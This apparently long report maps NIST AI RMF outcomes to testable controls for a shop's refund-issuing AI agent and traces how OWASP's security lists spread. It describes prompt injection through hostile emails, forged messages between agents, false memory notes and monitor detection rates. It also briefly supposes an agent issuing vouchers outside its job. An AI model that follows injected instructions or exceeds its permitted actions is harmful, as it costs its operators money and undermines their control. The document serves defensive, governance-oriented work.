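|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 1.6 (inventory) | No agent runs unlisted | Deployment software and the authorisation server reject agents without a current register entry | Engineer who runs deployments | Three attempts without a valid entry fail; a registered agent deploys | Log of the attempts; history of the register |
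| GOVERN 6.1 (third parties) | The agent loads only outside components that someone has reviewed | Every tool, package and model has a pinned version or fingerprint and a named reviewer | Lead developer | A tool with one changed word and a package with a new version both stay out until someone approves them; unchanged components load | Review notes; hashes; test log |
| MAP 3.5 (human oversight) | No refund above $200 depends on the model alone | The gateway holds the refund until an employee approves that exact order, amount and card | Head of customer service | No unapproved or altered refund goes through; staff reject at least 18 of 20 planted errors | Signed approvals; results for the planted errors |
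| MEASURE 2.7 (security and resilience) | Hostile text doesn't change what the agent tries to do | Each release passes an attack test first | Engineer who did not build the defences | 300 different hostile emails lead to no forbidden tool call; at least 95 of 100 ordinary requests succeed | Emails; model version; full results |
| MANAGE 2.4 (deactivation) | People can stop the agent and carry on without it | Any employee can stop it within 60 seconds, and staff can take over its work | Operations manager | In an unannounced drill every quarter, no refund succeeds after the 60 seconds, and a waiting customer gets a reply within 30 minutes | Times from the drill; list of faults and fixes |

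One person at a small company may hold three of these roles. This is tolerable as long as every row of the table has a name in it and someone else runs the tests.

### What the wording adds and leaves out

The requirement for GOVERN 6.1 covers less of the outcome than it seems to. The only third-party risk NIST names in that outcome is infringement of someone's "intellectual property or other rights", which a fingerprint can't prevent. The agent could send customers repair instructions copied from a manufacturer's manual even if every component has the right hash. The shop needs a rule on which texts the agent may reuse, and it probably needs a lawyer to spend an hour on its supplier contracts.

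GOVERN 6.1 covers policies and procedures, whereas MANAGE 3.1 covers monitoring third-party resources and applying controls to them. Strictly, a written rule that every tool needs a review is evidence for GOVERN 6.1, and the log of rejected components is evidence for MANAGE 3.1. An organization that reviews tools thoroughly but has no written rule could fail an audit on GOVERN 6.1, though a one-page policy would fix this.

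The requirement that covers the agent's tools should also cover its model, because an update by the model's provider could suddenly change how the agent handles refunds. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, publishes a control that ties each application to a model version the team has tested, and another that applies least privilege to external tools.

Under MAP 3.5, processes for human oversight must be "defined, assessed, and documented". An approval rule only defines the process; the signed approvals document it, and the planted errors assess it. Twenty planted errors is a small sample, because a team that catches 80% of errors on average would still catch at least 18 of the 20 about one time in five. The shop should combine the results from several quarters before trusting them.

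Under MAP 3.5, oversight must also follow the organisation's own policies. If the written policy sets the limit at $150 but the gateway enforces $200, the shop fails this outcome even if the gate passes every technical test. Comparing the two numbers takes a minute and can catch a mismatch introduced when someone changed a setting in a hurry.

The wording of MEASURE 2.7 is weaker still, since it only requires the organisation to evaluate and document security and resilience. An agent could fail every security test and still meet that requirement if the team documented the results thoroughly. The pass mark has to come from elsewhere, most naturally from the risk tolerance that the organisation documents under MAP 1.5.

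Suppose the shop expects 600 hostile emails a year. Its 300 clean attempts support a success rate of at most about 1%. If the gateway caught none of the successful attacks and each cost $200, the expected loss would be:

600 × 1% × $200 = $1,200 a year

A shop that tolerates $1,500 a year of such losses has tested enough, but one that tolerates only $500 needs a rate of about 0.4%, which takes roughly 720 clean attempts to support. The calculation is only a starting point, since it leaves out adaptive attackers and leaked addresses. Still, it gives a reason for the number 300, and most test reports give no reason for the number of attempts.

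Copying someone else's threshold is riskier. The readme of OWASP's *GenAI Security Crosswalk* lists thresholds for LAAF, a suite of attacks in six stages: 5% for injection, 10% for evasion and 0% for the other four. If the 5% is the share of attacks that may succeed, an attacker who sent 50 emails would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. That might be acceptable for an internal tool with three users, but hardly for a public inbox.

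"Resilience" needs a separate test because the attack test covers only security. In the test environment, the shop could cut the connection to the model's provider for an hour and check that no refund disappears or goes out twice when the connection returns. MEASURE 2.7 also refers to security "as identified in the map function", so the tests will miss any risk that wasn't listed during mapping. For example, if the list omits the agent's memory, nobody will test it by planting a false note.

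The important words in MANAGE 2.4 are "supersede, disengage, or deactivate". myctrl.tools' *MANAGE-2.4* describes superseding as bypassing the system. At the shop, staff would answer the inbox themselves, perhaps while the agent is still running. Disengaging could mean that the gateway refuses the agent's calls, and deactivating could mean that the program stops. A drill that tests only the stop button doesn't check whether customers still get answers, so the table also includes a reply within 30 minutes.

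The same subcategory calls for responsibilities to be "assigned and understood". A posted rota shows that the manager assigned them, but the shop needs the unannounced drill to check that employees understood them, as long as it tests someone other than the engineer who built the button. The shop also needs a written description of the agent's intended use, because employees are expected to step in when its behaviour departs from that use. An employee who never learned that vouchers were outside the agent's job may think the agent is being helpful when it starts issuing them.

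### Outcomes that need a decision

GOVERN 2.3 calls for executive leadership to take responsibility for decisions about the risks of AI systems. RockCyber turns this into a task too, with a written charter that names an executive who owns AI risk, board minutes that record the decision, and a contact whom every business unit knows to call. These are worth having, and an auditor can check the charter and minutes by reading them. But they show only that the company has named someone. The company learns whether that person takes responsibility after the agent has sent $945 to the wrong customer, when the executive either accepts responsibility for the $200 limit or blames the engineer who entered it.

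GOVERN 4.1, on fostering a "critical thinking and safety-first mindset", is harder to turn into a requirement. The shop could count how often employees report odd behaviour by the agent, and a year without any reports would be a bad sign. But if it set a target of five reports a month, employees would file five whatever the agent did. Measures of culture can help start a discussion, but they become unreliable when someone's bonus depends on them.

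The biggest decision is whether to use an agent at all. NIST describes an initial go/no-go decision at the end of Map, and MANAGE 1.1 calls for determining whether the system achieves its purposes and whether development or deployment should proceed. Test results inform that decision but don't settle it. An agent that handles 95 of 100 requests correctly may or may not be worth buying, depending on what happens to the customers who made the other five requests and what else the shop could do with the money.

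Under MANAGE 2.1, developers also consider whether there is a viable alternative without AI, which security lists rarely include. The shop could put a refund form on its website with fields for the order number, the number of damaged items and a photo. Ordinary code would look up the price and pay up to $200. Because the form has no language model, attackers couldn't hijack it with planted instructions. It couldn't read a hotel's spreadsheet or calm an angry customer, and people who lie about cracked kettles would get refunds as easily as they do from the agent. But if most of the 25 refunds a day are for a single kettle, the form may well be the better choice, with staff handling the rest.

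The shop can keep a short record of this decision, which no test can make for it. The record might show that on 3 March the owner chose to use the agent for refunds but not for warranty claims, that the main alternative was a form, and that the shop will reconsider the decision if losses exceed $500 in any month. The record needs to name a person, not just "the team", so that anyone with questions months later knows whom to ask.

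Outcomes like these should stay in the table, even though they have no test and annoy engineers. A team that works only from testable requirements can build a very secure agent that the business does not need.

### Risks that the framework barely prompts

Because the procedure starts from a subcategory, it can miss a risk that no subcategory covers explicitly. The clearest case is messages between agents. A developer who reads all 72 outcomes finds nothing about whether the courier's agent can forge a report of a lost parcel. MEASURE 2.4, on monitoring a system and its components in production, and MAP 4.2, on risk controls for components, are both broad enough to include this risk, but only a developer who already had it in mind would think of it there.

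For such risks, the shop can work in the opposite direction, from the OWASP agent list to NIST. For ASI07, it writes a requirement that the receiving software reject unsigned, altered and repeated messages, then files that requirement under MAP 4.2. The filing only helps when a customer's questionnaire follows NIST's numbering. The same approach applies to false notes in memory (ASI06).

According to Madatha, version 1.2 of the Berkeley profile (2026) adds material on human oversight, containment and accountability for delegated action to NIST's four functions. That makes it a better starting point for requirements than the framework itself for a team whose agents pass work to one another.

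Signatures don't protect against a hijacked partner agent, so a team may also want to monitor what the messages contain. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2026) reports a test of such a monitor on 1,000 synthetic messages, half of them attacks. Fixed rules alone reached an F1 score of 0.38. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A small language model, Gemma 4 12B, reached 0.86 and wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless messages. Those figures imply it caught roughly 420 of the 500 attacks.

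If the shop's agents exchanged 200 harmless messages a day, an 11% false alarm rate would mean about 22 false alarms, and the employee who reviews them would soon stop reading. Real traffic also contains far fewer attacks than the test did, so most alarms would be false. It would be better to let only the most precise rules act on their own and send everything else to the model. This arrangement matched the model's score in the same test. The rules took well under a millisecond per message, compared with several seconds for a model running on a laptop.

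The results also depended heavily on tuning. A second model, Qwen3 8B, rose from 0.56 to 0.80 after Gosmar and Dahl adjusted its thresholds on a separate part of the data. The shop would therefore have to set a threshold using its own messages, and it shouldn't assume it will score 0.86. The prototype also only monitored traffic and could not block a message before delivery, so the gateway still has to do the blocking for refunds.

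### What others have tested and what they have only mapped

Several published works claim to turn frameworks like NIST's into something engineers can use. The evidence supporting them varies considerably.

| Work | What it connects | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| *AAGATE* | The four functions with security methods and software components | A design that its authors offer for testing |
| Madatha's control plane | Five gaps in the management of coding agents with five mechanisms | Tests of whether each mechanism blocks violations |
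| *AI Security Priorities* | Problems in AI security with projects that could address them | Rankings by experts |
| RockCyber's playbook | NIST outcomes with tasks, owners and completion conditions | A consultant's advice |

Besides its single chokepoint, *AAGATE* specifies components for each function. Under Govern, it requires an automated build to sign developers' code and the cluster to reject anything without a valid signature. This is close to the shop's checks for GOVERN 1.6 and 6.1. Under Measure, *AAGATE* scores security signals with OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System and uses a decision tree to choose a response, such as an alert or quarantine. Under Manage, one agent re-examines the other agents' plans before they act, and another can trigger a "millisecond kill-switch".

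The paper fairly calls this combination of methods a "strong, defensible hypothesis", since a switch that should work in milliseconds is only a design goal until someone times it in a drill. *AAGATE* also uses a language model to translate regulations and internal rules into policy code, and describes the result as transparent and directly auditable. A person can read the code, but the model might turn "approval above $200" into "approval above $2,000", or apply the limit to each refund instead of each order. The shop would have to test the translated rule with refunds of $200.00 and $200.01, as it would if a programmer had written the code.

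The control plane for coding agents has a narrower aim and better evidence. Madatha starts from gaps in how companies manage the files that steer coding agents, not from NIST's functions, and builds mechanisms that check hashes at installation, enforce permission levels before the model runs, and stop work that skips a stage. The tests deliberately introduced violations in sets of 10 to 20, and each mechanism enforced its rule. Twenty cases would be far too few to test a language model, but they are more informative for ordinary code because the same input gives the same result. The remaining doubt is whether the cases include the tricks a real attacker would use.

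Madatha leaves the question of whether developers do better with the system to future work. Madatha also acknowledges that the system records the links from each requirement to its files and tests only when the agent calls a tool to do so. An auditor can find a missing link afterwards, but the software doesn't prevent the omission.

The rankings by Gekker and colleagues can help a team decide which requirements to work on first, though they don't provide tests or translate NIST's outcomes into requirements. Experts ranked specifications for first-rate red-teaming second for cost-effectiveness and incident response playbooks third. These correspond roughly to the shop's work on MEASURE 2.7 and MANAGE 2.4. The high rank for red-teaming specifications suggests that the experts don't consider existing ones good enough, which fits the shop's trouble justifying a threshold. Three of the paper's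 authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming.

Agreement between these works is weaker evidence than it looks because the same people wrote several of them. For example, RockCyber's chief executive co-wrote *AAGATE* and is on the core team of OWASP's agent project.

Many other translations are only mappings. The website for OWASP's guide to securing agentic applications has an interactive graph that connects NIST's functions with AISVS controls, according to OWASP's project page, which could save developers time searching. The Secure Controls Framework's mapping is much less helpful. It links NIST's outcome on understanding, managing and documenting legal requirements to a control under which "mechanisms exist" to identify, understand, document and manage them. This mostly repeats the outcome, so it gives programmers little more guidance on how to implement it.

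### OWASP's crosswalk and what a link shows

The largest of these mappings for AI security may be OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), released on 1 September. It links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including NIST's, ISO standards, the EU AI Act and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In a copy of the readme from April, the total was 41: ten from the LLM list, ten from the agent list and 21 from a list of data-security risks. OWASP (2026) also announced that the 2026 edition of the LLM list has more mappings to NIST and other frameworks than before.

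A crosswalk of this size saves work. If one customer asks the shop about NIST and another about ISO 27001, an engineer can look up ASI03 and find the relevant entries in both without reading either document from the beginning. OWASP also recommends using the crosswalk to assess gaps in coverage. The April version offered a web page where users could select the frameworks they implement and see their gaps at once, with an option to upload test results as a check. Without that check, the score would depend on the easily missed assumption that a company with a linked control in place has dealt with the vulnerability.

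One link shows the problem. The April readme describes the mapping from the agent list to AI RMF 1.0 as anchoring "autonomy policy" in GV-1.7. An autonomy policy sets out what an agent may do without a person, such as issuing refunds of up to $200. GOVERN 1.7, in NIST's text, is about decommissioning AI systems and phasing them out safely. Two shops could come out like this:

| | Has a policy on the agent's autonomy | Meets GOVERN 1.7 |
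|---|---|---|
| The first shop caps refunds and requires approval above $200, but has no plan for retiring the agent | Yes | No |
| The second shop has a full plan to revoke the agent's keys, delete its memory and move its work to staff, but lets it refund any amount until then | No | Yes |

Both entries are about people keeping control of an agent, and both may involve taking away its credentials, but meeting either one doesn't satisfy the other. The link may also be a poor choice, because GOVERN 3.2, on roles in the oversight of AI systems, looks like a closer match. OWASP may have changed the link in the September release.

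NIST's own crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001 has better links but the same limit. It links GOVERN 1.6 to entries on data, tooling and computing resources. Those entries are a sensible place to look, but the shop could document every resource that the support agent uses and still not know that someone in purchasing has started a second agent. NIST also based the crosswalk on the final draft of the ISO standard, so a careful reader would check it against the published text.

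NIST has a more exact way to describe such links. NIST's *Relationship*, a glossary entry, lists five types for mappings based on set theory. If each entry is a set of things to do, the types support different conclusions for a shop that has met entry B and wants to know about entry A:

| Relationship | Has the shop also met entry A? |
|---|---|
| A is equal to B | Yes |
| A is a subset of B | Yes, because B includes everything in A |
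| A is a superset of B | Only in part |
| A intersects with B | Only in part |
| A is not related to B | B gives no reason to think so |

The autonomy policy and GOVERN 1.7 overlap only partly, if at all. A plain link between them doesn't show this, and readers in a hurry tend to treat every link as "equal to". *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) sets out NIST's approach, which lets people record relationships in different degrees of detail. More detailed records take longer to make, and somebody would have to judge each of the hundreds of links in OWASP's crosswalk. The effort seems worthwhile for the few dozen links a company relies on.

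FINOS describes the mapping from its own AI controls to a set of rules for detecting attacks on agents as "one-way and lossy", because the rules relate to a control's purpose but aren't equivalent to it. OWASP's crosswalk between the agent list and AIUC-1, a certification framework for AI, maps the two in both directions and identifies eight areas where AIUC-1 may need new or broader requirements, including agent identity and containment. A list of what doesn't match is often the most useful part of a crosswalk, because it shows where a team has work to do.

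Dhiman (2026) argues in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* that the usual crosswalks between NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act are incomplete and sometimes misleading, because the three differ in legal status, in what they govern and in how they define risk. ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's management system, while the EU law covers particular AI systems and the companies that supply or use them. A certificate for the shop's management system would therefore not show that its agent complies with the law. Dhiman proposes a shared set of controls and evidence, with a separate verdict for each framework. Dhiman acknowledges that nobody has yet validated the proposal in the field, but the idea is practical. The shop can show the same record of its shutdown drill to every customer who asks, then explain separately how much of each framework the record covers.

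Before relying on a crosswalk, a team can check a sample of it. For mappings made by language models, Cloud Security Alliance's *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* recommends comparing several raters on perhaps 20 to 30 controls, chosen to cover all the categories. The team then calculates kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance. The Alliance also warns that models can invent plausible categories. A simple script can catch these by looking up each identifier in the original framework. But the script would accept GV-1.7 because GOVERN 1.7 exists, so someone has to read the subcategory to notice that it is about decommissioning.

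## Why OWASP's lists are widely adopted

OWASP based its crosswalk on its own lists, which works because many developers and security teams already know them. OWASP published its first list, for web applications, in 2003, and within two years the payment-card industry had included it in its rules. The later lists for language models and agents used the same format and had an audience from the start.

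### From a press release to a payment-card rule

OWASP's first list named the ten most critical security problems in web applications. Jeff Williams, chief executive of the web-application security firm Aspect Security, announced it on a security mailing list in *OWASP Identifies Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Vulnerabilities* (Williams, 2003). He argued that organisations spent heavily on securing their networks and forgot about their applications. The announcement also quoted Stephen Christey of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that catalogues software flaws. He expected the list to help customers as well as programmers, because customers could ask vendors to meet a minimum standard and find out which ones did not.

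In its notes on the 2004 edition of the list, OWASP (2004) admitted that there were no reliable statistics on web security problems and no "right" answer about which ones belonged in the top ten. The list still spread, and OWASP's *Top 10 2004* (2004) mentions versions in English, French, Japanese and Korean, with a Spanish one on the way.

In December 2004, the card industry gave merchants a compliance reason to read OWASP's list. Visa's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2004) applied to every merchant and service provider that stored, processed or transmitted card data. Requirement 6.5 referred them to the list by name and repeated its ten categories as items 6.5.1 to 6.5.10. SC Media's *Shedding some light on PCI DSS* later summarized the early guidance as "test for the OWASP top 10".

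The rule also gave toolmakers a defined set of flaws to design their tools around. MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), still has a page called *Weaknesses in OWASP Top Ten (2004)*, which groups the flaws in that edition "as required for compliance with PCI DSS version 1.1".

The list was less than two years old when Visa cited it, so the rule can't explain its early success. The rule probably explains much of the list's later adoption, since shops that had never heard of OWASP now had to deal with the list to take cards.

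The card industry has since moved away from naming the Top Ten. Requirement 6.2.4 of the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) instead describes kinds of attack, such as injection and attacks on access control. The guidance notes still recommend other OWASP documents.

### What made the list easy to use

A web application can have hundreds of different flaws. In TechBeacon's *OWASP Top Ten update*, John Steven of the software company Synopsys calls the list "a massive innovation" because its ten items made them manageable, even for a small business. A tester who finds 300 flaws in a small shop's website can report them under ten headings, and the owner may remember most of those headings a week later.

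Each entry also has an identifier that software can include in its reports. TechBeacon's *OWASP's Top Ten update* reports that vulnerability scanners use the Top Ten to classify flaws, as do bug-bounty portals, through which companies pay outsiders to report them. Tenable, for example, published a guide to checking web applications against the OWASP Top 10 and PCI DSS with its Nessus scanner. Developers can therefore come across the list in a scan report without ever visiting OWASP's website.

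These identifiers are stable only if people include the year. Injection was third in the 2021 edition and is fifth in the 2025 edition, so a buyer may misread "number three" in an old contract. MITRE avoids this by using labels such as A01:2025.

Companies could also reuse the list in their training slides without asking a lawyer, because OWASP (2007) released that year's edition under a Creative Commons licence. The licence lets anyone copy, translate or adapt the text, even in a paid course, as long as they credit OWASP and share the result on the same terms.

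Free access can't be essential, though, because paid standards also spread. In *The current state of security* (2024), a study of the German software industry, interviewees named both OWASP's guidelines and ISO 27001, a security standard that companies normally have to buy. None mentioned the Common Criteria, another standard that appears often in the research literature.

Open authorship also helps because people who worked on a list have a reason to promote it, and an open project can have many more contributors than a small standards committee. Torsten Gigler had been translating the web list into German since 2010 when he became one of its leaders in 2017, according to a talk by OWASP (2018). When the agent list came out, OWASP published endorsements from people at AWS, Microsoft, Cisco and many smaller companies, and several of those people had contributed to the list.

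OWASP originally expected to update the web list every year. New editions instead came out in 2007, 2010, 2013, 2017, 2021 and 2025, according to *Twenty Years of OWASP Top 10*, a set of lecture slides by Muhammad, Poll and Vranken. The slower pace may have helped adoption, because trainers can teach the same ten entries for three or four years and toolmakers don't have to relabel their reports every year. The LLM list has changed faster, with editions for 2025 and 2026, which suits a newer technology but makes more work for everyone who cites it.

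The lists also make good teaching material. Readings for an MIT course on computer security have included two editions of the web list, the 2013 *OWASP Top 10* by Williams and Wichers and the 2017 *OWASP Top 10* by van der Stock, Glas and colleagues. For teaching agent security, Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe code samples, hackathons and FinBot, an application that people can practise attacking. The payment card standard PCI DSS adds to the demand, since it now requires developers of custom software in its scope to have security training at least once every 12 months, and a trainer can build a one-day course around a list's ten entries.

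### How the AI lists gained from the web list

OWASP released its first list for language-model applications in 2023, when companies were rushing to connect their products to models like the one behind ChatGPT. Developers already used "OWASP Top 10" as shorthand for the security basics, so the new list needed little introduction. In March 2025, OWASP renamed the project behind the list the GenAI Security Project and promoted it to flagship status (OWASP, 2025). The project released its list for agents that December.

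OWASP's lists were probably also adopted because they came early, since developers with deadlines tend to use whatever guidance exists. In OWASP's announcement of the 2026 LLM list, the chief executive of Evoke Security recalls that OWASP's research was "one of the only resources that existed" on securing agents. Evoke sponsors the project, which gives it a reason to praise OWASP's work.

A government's security rules also refer to the LLM list, much as PCI DSS refers to the web list. The Australian Signals Directorate is an intelligence and cyber-security agency, and its *Information Security Manual June 2024 Changes* (2024) added a control, ISM-1923, which recommended that developers of language-model applications mitigate the risks on OWASP's list.

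Eighteen months later, Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual December 2025 changes* (2025) replaced the reference to OWASP with 11 of the agency's own controls for AI applications. They include fine-grained permissions and limits on how often people can query a model. Some headings, such as "Excessive agency" and "Unbounded consumption", are still OWASP's terms.

In both cases, the rule-maker started with OWASP's list and later wrote something more specific. This makes sense because a specific requirement, such as a rate limit, is easier to test than "mitigate the Top 10". Counting only the rules that name OWASP would therefore miss some of its influence.

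### Similar documents that spread less

A short format, identifiers and OWASP's name are not enough to get a list widely adopted, since OWASP's machine-learning lists have not done well. An early project on the top five machine-learning risks planned annual releases, but the latest news on OWASP's archived page is from June 2018. A later list has ten entries, and OWASP still labels it a draft.

Some organisations refer to the newer list. FINOS's *OWASP ML Security Top 10* links to entries such as ML02:2023, on poisoned data. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* includes the list in its references, along with OWASP's GenAI project and MITRE ATLAS. But toolmakers have little reason to base reports on a draft that may soon change.

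The machine-learning list also has a smaller potential audience. Several of its entries are mainly about training models, whereas the shop and most other businesses pay to use models trained by others. The LLM list covers problems that any developer with an API key can quickly cause. Its finished edition and larger audience probably both mattered, but this comparison can't separate their effects.

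| | OWASP web list | OWASP machine-learning list | CWE Top 25 | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 entries | 10 entries | 25 entries | A large catalogue |
| Identifiers | Need the year, as in A01:2025 | Need the year, as in ML02:2023 | Permanent, as in CWE-89 | Yes |
| Finished editions | Every three or four years | Still a draft | Every year since 2019 | Updated as attacks change |
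| Most useful to | Web developers and their managers | People who train models | Programmers and toolmakers | Analysts who study attackers |

Managers and journalists seem to quote OWASP's web list rather than MITRE's CWE Top 25, a yearly ranking of software weaknesses, even though the CWE list is also free to read and comes out more often. The CWE list also has better identifiers, because CWE-89 always means SQL injection.

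OWASP's lists are probably widely adopted partly because they are short. At least five entries in the 2025 CWE Top 25, including SQL injection and cross-site scripting, fall under the single OWASP heading "Injection", as the categories in the slides by Muhammad and colleagues show. The single heading is easier to put in a contract or explain to a board, though the separate entries are more useful to a programmer who has to fix one of those flaws.

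OWASP's lists can be used alongside MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which groups individual weaknesses under OWASP's categories. A scanner can therefore report both labels for the same flaw. Managers can use the OWASP category to see what kind of problem it is, and programmers can use the CWE number to look up the specific weakness.

It is also unclear whether ATLAS is used less than the LLM list. OWASP maps its own entries to ATLAS. ATLAS may have different readers, because it describes attackers' techniques, which a team needs when investigating an incident.

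OWASP's AI Exchange, a much longer guide than its top ten lists, has also been successful, and it has influence through formal standards. According to OWASP, the guide's founder, Rob van der Veer, works on two ISO standards and was elected by EU member states as co-editor in the standards work for the EU AI Act. Most developers may never read the guide, but they may have to follow standards that draw on it.

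### Downloads, mentions and actual use

The 2026 LLM list had more than 10,000 downloads in its first 48 hours. OWASP also reports that the project has passed 30,000 LinkedIn members. Both figures show that people are paying attention, but they don't measure how many developers use the list, since people can download it without opening it and join a LinkedIn group with one click.

The web list has better evidence of use because it appears in payment card rules and scanning tools, but many developers don't know it. In *Is Secure Coding Education in the Industry Needed?* (2021), a survey of industrial developers, 40% of those using Python and Java knew the OWASP standard. That is only slightly more than the 38.6% of C and C++ developers who knew MISRA, a set of coding rules for those languages. Only 5.3% of the Python and Java group knew a German government standard, but that comparison is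 less fair because the survey was worldwide. Developers who know a standard also may not follow it.

For the agent list, Sotiropoulos and colleagues name several organisations that have used OWASP's work:

- Microsoft refers to OWASP's agent threats document in its own work on how agents fail.
- NVIDIA draws heavily on OWASP's guide to modelling threats in a framework for agents.
- GoDaddy has put OWASP's proposed naming service for agents into production.

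GoDaddy's example is the strongest because the company changed a running system. But the post came out on the day OWASP released the agent list, so all three examples concern earlier documents. They show that large companies take the project seriously, which is some reason to expect them to use the agent list too.

There seems to be no published survey of how many teams use the LLM list or the agent list, but Check Point has surveyed companies about related security practices. According to TechInformed's *AI security plans outpace enterprise controls, report finds*, only 17% of organisations had broadly deployed controls such as input validation and authorisation of tool use across their AI applications. Another 56% had no formal security testing for generative AI applications, or tested them only occasionally. Check Point sells security products and so has an interest in finding gaps, but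 the figures suggest that many companies that have heard of prompt injection have done little about it.

A survey of what teams changed because of the list would be more useful. For example, the shop might read ASI02 and add a cap to its refund function, or it might only put the OWASP logo on a slide, and the download count would be the same in either case.

### Customers, insurers, bank examiners and state laws

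Companies also adopt these documents because someone else asks them to. Christey's 2003 idea that customers could use the list to question vendors fits the way large companies buy software. The hotel chain's purchasing department can't inspect the shop's code, but it can send a questionnaire with a line for each of the ten risks. The shop then has to learn the list to answer, and may send the same questions to the courier whose agent it uses. This can spread a list quickly even if nobody checks the answers.

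PCI DSS still applies to the shop if it handles card data. Requirement 6.2.4 covers SQL injection and other "injection-type flaws" in custom software. An assessor might argue that this includes prompt injection, at least for an agent connected to systems that hold card numbers. The requirement doesn't mention language models, so another assessor could reasonably disagree.

Insurers have their own reasons to want a standard. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT that found lawsuits related to generative AI in the United States grew 978% between 2021 and 2025. The percentage doesn't show the number of lawsuits, which was probably small in 2021. The article also warns that standard insurance policies leave significant gaps in coverage.

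An insurer that wants to fill those gaps needs a way to tell careful companies from careless ones. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, is an attempt to provide one. The company behind it, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines the standard with audits and insurance. If the shop sought certification, it could use OWASP's crosswalk to find work it had already done, such as its tests of the refund credential. The crosswalk may also influence the standard. If a future version of AIUC-1 includes the broader requirements that OWASP suggested in the crosswalk, companies that want the certificate will follow part of OWASP's advice even if they haven't read the agent list.

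Bank supervision has had a weaker effect so far. In April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued new guidance with the Federal Reserve on managing model risk. The guidance left out generative and agentic AI, which the agencies considered too new and fast-moving. The agencies said in the OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) that they planned to ask for information on how banks use these technologies. Examiners can still ask about an agent when they review a bank's security, operations or vendors. A bank that expects such questions has a reason to put them to its software suppliers, and a well-known list is a convenient source of questions.

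State laws have given companies a reason to follow the NIST framework rather than OWASP's lists. According to Dhiman, Colorado's original AI Act let companies defend themselves in court on the basis that they followed the framework or ISO/IEC 42001. The state repealed and replaced that law in 2026. A company that had adopted the framework only for the legal defence would have lost its reason to follow it, though its refund caps and shutdown drills would still work just as well.

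The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, passed in 2025, creates a similar incentive. It protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, if the company also substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised risk-management framework for AI. The OWASP agent list is a list of risks rather than a risk-management framework, so a company that relied on it alone would have a weak argument that it met this condition.

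These laws can still help OWASP indirectly. A company that says it follows NIST's framework needs evidence that it does, and a team can produce test results for OWASP's entries more easily than evidence of a "safety-first mindset". OWASP has encouraged companies to use its lists this way by mapping them to NIST's documents.

### The 2017 dispute over vendor influence

Companies that sell security products gain from lists of security risks, and in 2017 this nearly ruined the web list. A draft edition added an entry, A7, "Insufficient Attack Protection", which called for applications to detect and block attacks while running. Companies could do this by buying a certain kind of product.

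Jeff Williams and Dave Wichers were the draft's two lead authors. By then, Williams was chief technology officer of Contrast Security, which sold such a product, and Wichers's company was one of its customers. According to TechBeacon, Williams also wrote a post on Contrast's website promoting the product as a way to meet the new entry.

James Kettle, head of research at the testing company PortSwigger, saw signs of "a cynical attempt by a company to sell more of their products". Mic Whitehorn-Gillam, a security consultant, found the allegation unsettling but thought there was not enough evidence for it.

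One objection to A7 came from Waratek, a competitor that sold the same kind of product. Waratek argued that lacking a product isn't a vulnerability, and that even the appearance of a conflict of interest threatened OWASP's credibility. Its objection deserves some weight because it stood to gain sales from A7, although it may also have disliked seeing a rival write the list.

Williams replied in Contrast Security's *Adding "A7"* that the project had an open call for data and a public comment period, but that very few people took part. Williams also pointed out that Contrast benefited far more from older entries such as SQL injection. An insider made a similar defence on OWASP's blog, calling the release the most open so far (OWASP, 2017).

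The process was open enough for critics to see A7 and object before it became final. But a process that anyone may join can still produce a biased result if the few people with time to take part work for vendors.

At a meeting in June 2017, OWASP rejected the draft Top 10, and a new team led by Andrew van der Stock took over. The team ran a survey that drew more than 500 responses and collected data on about 114,000 applications. CyberScoop's *OWASP postpones publication of Top 10 app vulnerabilities draft* (2017) reported that the team postponed the next draft because so much data arrived late. OWASP released the final edition that November "after a difficult gestation" (OWASP, 2017).

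The new leaders also required that developers be able to deal with every issue on the list without paying for tools or services (van der Stock, Smithline and colleagues, 2017). They opened up the text so that people could trace its history. Vendors were still involved after these reforms. Much of the new data came from companies such as Veracode, Checkmarx and Synopsys, which had it because they sell security testing.

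Williams's idea later appeared in PCI DSS, which since 31 March 2025 has required an automated tool that continually detects and prevents attacks on public-facing web applications. The card industry evidently considers such tools worthwhile. Waratek's objection still holds, though, because requiring a tool is appropriate in rules for merchants but goes beyond the purpose of a list of risks.

### Vendors and the AI lists

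The lists for language models and agents raise the same concern. When OWASP announced the 2026 LLM list, it also announced four new sponsors (F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo) and promoted an expanded directory of AI security products. Some of the lists' leaders work for vendors. Steve Wilson, a leader of the LLM list, works for Exabeam, and Keren Katz, a co-leader of the agent list, works for Tenable.

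Some endorsements read like advertisements. The security company HUMAN described the agent list's entries as "the threats HUMAN has been preparing the industry for" and then named its product. A vendor that can present its product as an answer to an entry such as ASI01 has a reason to tell every customer about that entry. This gives OWASP free advertising and helps explain why a new list gets so much publicity so quickly. The entries may still be correct, since companies often build products for real problems.

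OWASP says that hundreds of people contributed and that an expert board reviewed the agent list. The reviewers included Apostol Vassilev of NIST and two researchers from the Alan Turing Institute in London. These three provided a real check because neither institution sells security products. But the board was not independent of industry, since at least six of the eleven reviewers Sotiropoulos and colleagues name worked for companies such as Microsoft, AWS, Oracle and Cisco.

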